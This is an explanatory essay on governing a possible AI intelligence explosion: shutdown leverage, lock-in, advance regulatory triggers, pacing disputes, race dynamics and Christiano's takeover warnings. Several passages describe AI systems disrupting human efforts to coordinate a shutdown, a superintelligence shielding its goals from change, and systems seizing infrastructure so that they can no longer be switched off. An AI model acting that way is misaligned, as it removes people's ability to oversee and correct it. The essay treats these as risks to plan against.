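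A superintelligence's dependence on electricity and chips gives outsiders influence only if they can cut off the supply. Suppose a dangerous system has copies in ten countries, and each government has an independent 90 per cent chance of shutting down the copies on its territory when asked. The chance that all ten succeed is about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). Some governments might refuse because their hospitals or armies had come to rely on the system. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), which covers Christiano's second lecture, reports that giving up AI is risky for anyone whose rivals keep using it, and that people might struggle to agree on a shutdown, especially if AI systems were disrupting their efforts to coordinate.

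The dependence may also be temporary. Increasingly capable systems could take over robots and other infrastructure, and outsiders could no longer switch off any power station that the systems could run themselves. Anyone who wants to use this leverage has to preserve it, for instance by making sure that people can still physically disconnect a data centre, and be willing to use it early.

### Lock-in

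Lock-in occurs when early choices fix the long-run future and people can no longer reverse them. An ordinary bad law doesn't cause lock-in because a later parliament can repeal it, but one that also abolished elections might. During an intelligence explosion, a group could cause lock-in by using AI to make its rule permanent, or a superintelligence could do so by protecting its original goals against any change.

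People who can't foresee an outcome have a strong reason to avoid fixing it. Suppose a society has to choose between two constitutions for the next 100 years. The right one is worth 1 unit of value a year and the wrong one nothing. If the society has a 60 per cent chance of guessing correctly and can't change its mind, its expected total is 60. Alternatively, it can live under a clumsy compromise worth half a unit a year for ten years, study the question, and then choose with a 90 per cent chance of being right. Its expected total is then

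10 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.9 = 86.

The compromise is the better plan even though it is worse than the right constitution in every one of those ten years. If the first guess had been 95 per cent reliable, choosing at once would have been better, with a total of 95. So the less people can foresee, the more they should give up to keep the choice open.

This reasoning works only if somebody can keep the choice open. If a society left everything undecided, a less scrupulous group might decide for it, so the society would need a few firm rules, such as one that nobody may cancel the final vote.

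Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal for a slower transition tries to preserve this kind of freedom. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development and keep the process reversible. Even then, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. At that rate, the economy would grow to about 16 times its size during a president's four-year term. Voters could in principle undo the president's decisions, but they would have little time to find out which ones they regretted.

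### What has to come first

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what would happen if AI produced a century of technological progress in a decade. Human deliberation wouldn't speed up to match, and leaders would still need to sleep. At ten times the speed, the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

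They agree that people could leave many problems to well-behaved superintelligent advisers, who would probably solve them better. A government needn't work out today how to divide up distant galaxies if it will soon have much wiser help. But the advisers will arrive too late for some decisions. Somebody will already control them by then, and may not want advice on sharing power.

Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about governments in a paper published in September 2026. They write that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. If AI is advancing at ten times today's pace, a law that takes 18 months to pass will take effect after what would now be 15 years of progress. The paper sets out three priorities.

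The first is to find out what is happening inside AI companies. Companies use new systems internally before they sell them, so research could become largely automated without outsiders noticing. Besides reports to governments, the paper suggests that independent bodies might evaluate systems before companies use them internally, or place staff inside the companies permanently. The US nuclear regulator similarly bases inspectors at power plants.

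The second priority is to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Governments could limit how much capability may increase in a given period, or require adequate monitoring before a company scales up its automated research. They could arrange with data centre operators to pause only particular kinds of work under an emergency order, so that unrelated services such as email would keep running. They could require companies to run some tests on computers with no outside connection. Countries could share reports of incidents, develop ways of checking whether others were keeping an agreement, and rehearse an explosion in war games.

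Powers like these are open to abuse. The paper's example is a government that slows research at every company except one it favours. Outsiders would then have helped create the concentration of power they were trying to prevent. A published rule that applied to every company above a stated capability level would be harder to misuse than a minister's discretion, though someone would still have to measure capability.

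The third priority is to prepare society to adapt. This includes making emergency plans for mass unemployment or loss of control, improving medical defences against engineered diseases, and giving citizens access to AI good enough to help them detect and contest unlawful uses of AI by their government. Many of these safeguards take years to build. Most would also be useful if no explosion occurred, so governments can start on them without knowing the value of r.

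The paper warns that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". It could close because governments are too slow or because somebody has become too powerful to stop. Advance preparation helps with slowness. A parliament could pass a law today that takes effect, without another vote, only if AI systems complete, say, half of a company's research with only broad supervision. Such preparation would help much less against an actor who could ignore the law.

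Companies might avoid setting off an automatic trigger by keeping a measured share just below the limit, and a trigger that went off by mistake could discredit the whole system. Companies can also write exceptions into their own commitments. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). That clause may be sensible for one company, but if every company adopted it, a single release by the least careful one could allow all the others to relax their requirements.

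### The dispute over pace

A letter about the pace of AI development appeared at the end of July 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on how industry and government could keep AI from slipping beyond human control. The Korea Times describes its proposals as outside evaluators embedded in companies, capability thresholds, and a path towards shared standards. It calls them a strong baseline but says a single company can't deliver them. It argues that a slowdown should provide time to build ways to catch covert development, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities, and joint monitoring of incidents.

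Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who discussed the essay on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, which makes it hard to say what "pacing" it would mean, though he still preferred that word to "pause". His objection is serious for a rule that limits capability directly. A rule that limited the computing power used for automated research would be easier to check, although more efficient software could gradually weaken it.

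ChinaTalk reports that Donald Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy. Axios (September 2026) summed up his position in the headline *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*. A president can act faster than a legislature, which would be an advantage in an intelligence explosion, but without reporting requirements he would depend on what the companies chose to tell him.

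Participants in the ChinaTalk discussion also considered a reply from David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, and whether product liability could work instead. Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause without requiring a regulator to foresee it, which is an advantage when outcomes are hard to predict. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a product with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company expects to pay at most $10 billion, so it has too little reason to be careful. Liability would also fail if a catastrophe destroyed the courts, because nobody could sue.

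Competition is the most common reason for not slowing down. As Rodriguez explains, a company that holds back for a week may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so none wants to go first even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer. In a simplified version with two companies, the market is worth 100. They split it equally if they make the same choice, but a company that races against one that paces itself gets 80. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the market is 5 per cent if both pace themselves, 15 per cent if one races and 20 per cent if both do. Each company can then expect the following:

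| This company's choice | If the other paces itself | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace itself | 47.5 | 17 |
| Race | 68 | 40 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 40, although both would prefer 47.5. An enforceable agreement would solve the problem, which is why proposals for pacing emphasize verification so heavily.

But the table counts a catastrophe only as lost sales. Suppose the directors also counted it as a loss of 500, perhaps because it would harm them and their families. Pacing would then be worth 22.5 if the rival paced and −58 if it raced, while racing would be worth −7 and −60. A company would do better to pace itself whatever its rival did. Competition is therefore a weaker excuse for people who say that the risk is high and that they care about it. Irving complains that the heads of AI companies don't want to hear arguments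 for slowing down unilaterally.

The comparison between countries is similar, but with less trust and poorer information. In at least one precedent, reported by the Korea Times, the United States and China agreed in November 2024 that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be left to AI. But each side gave up little in that agreement, whereas a slowdown would require both to give up something they want.

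Delay can do harm even if everyone agrees to it. ChinaTalk's guests considered how an 18-month pause would set back cancer cures. If faster AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, which is a generous assumption, the pause would lead to 15 million deaths. To prevent as many expected deaths as it caused, it would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive by about 0.19 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk of that catastrophe is one in a million should therefore reject the pause, while someone who thinks it is 10 per cent should accept the pause if it removes even a fiftieth of the risk, unless it lets a more reckless developer take the lead.

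Rodriguez adds that stopping work on more powerful models would still leave researchers with the existing ones, which they have barely begun to use. Some of the cures might therefore arrive during the pause.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a president who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

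He also said that he had no model for calculating the probability of a takeover, so any figure was subjective. He thought the probability would be about 50% if AI were developed by the fastest and easiest route, and he hoped a slower route would make it much lower. For planning, the difference in risk between the two routes matters more than either estimate.

Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports a less alarmed reading by the website Gizmodo. In September, Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. Gizmodo also noted that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, though it thought it would be cynical to consider only that. A 15 per cent chance is still far above the level at which the pause in the earlier example would be worthwhile, provided that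 a pause would reduce the risk.

Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now so that they have the means to stop later. In the interview that thezvi (2026) discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he explains that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed releasing it for safety reasons, someone might well steal the system or the methods behind it. The company would have given up its lead without making anyone safer. Good security therefore has to be in place before a pause, and it takes time to build.

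Some of what these proposals call for already exists. California passed a law on transparency in frontier AI in September 2025, and the European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). But Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI systems that companies use for their own research or don't specify what companies should report about them. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, the Korea Times reports, but the companies have no common benchmark.

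The arrangement closest to the first of the three priorities still falls short of it. Infobae reports that, by Christiano's account, three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data on whether AI progress could keep accelerating. They reached a conclusion similar to his, that it probably could, but were unable to publish the results.
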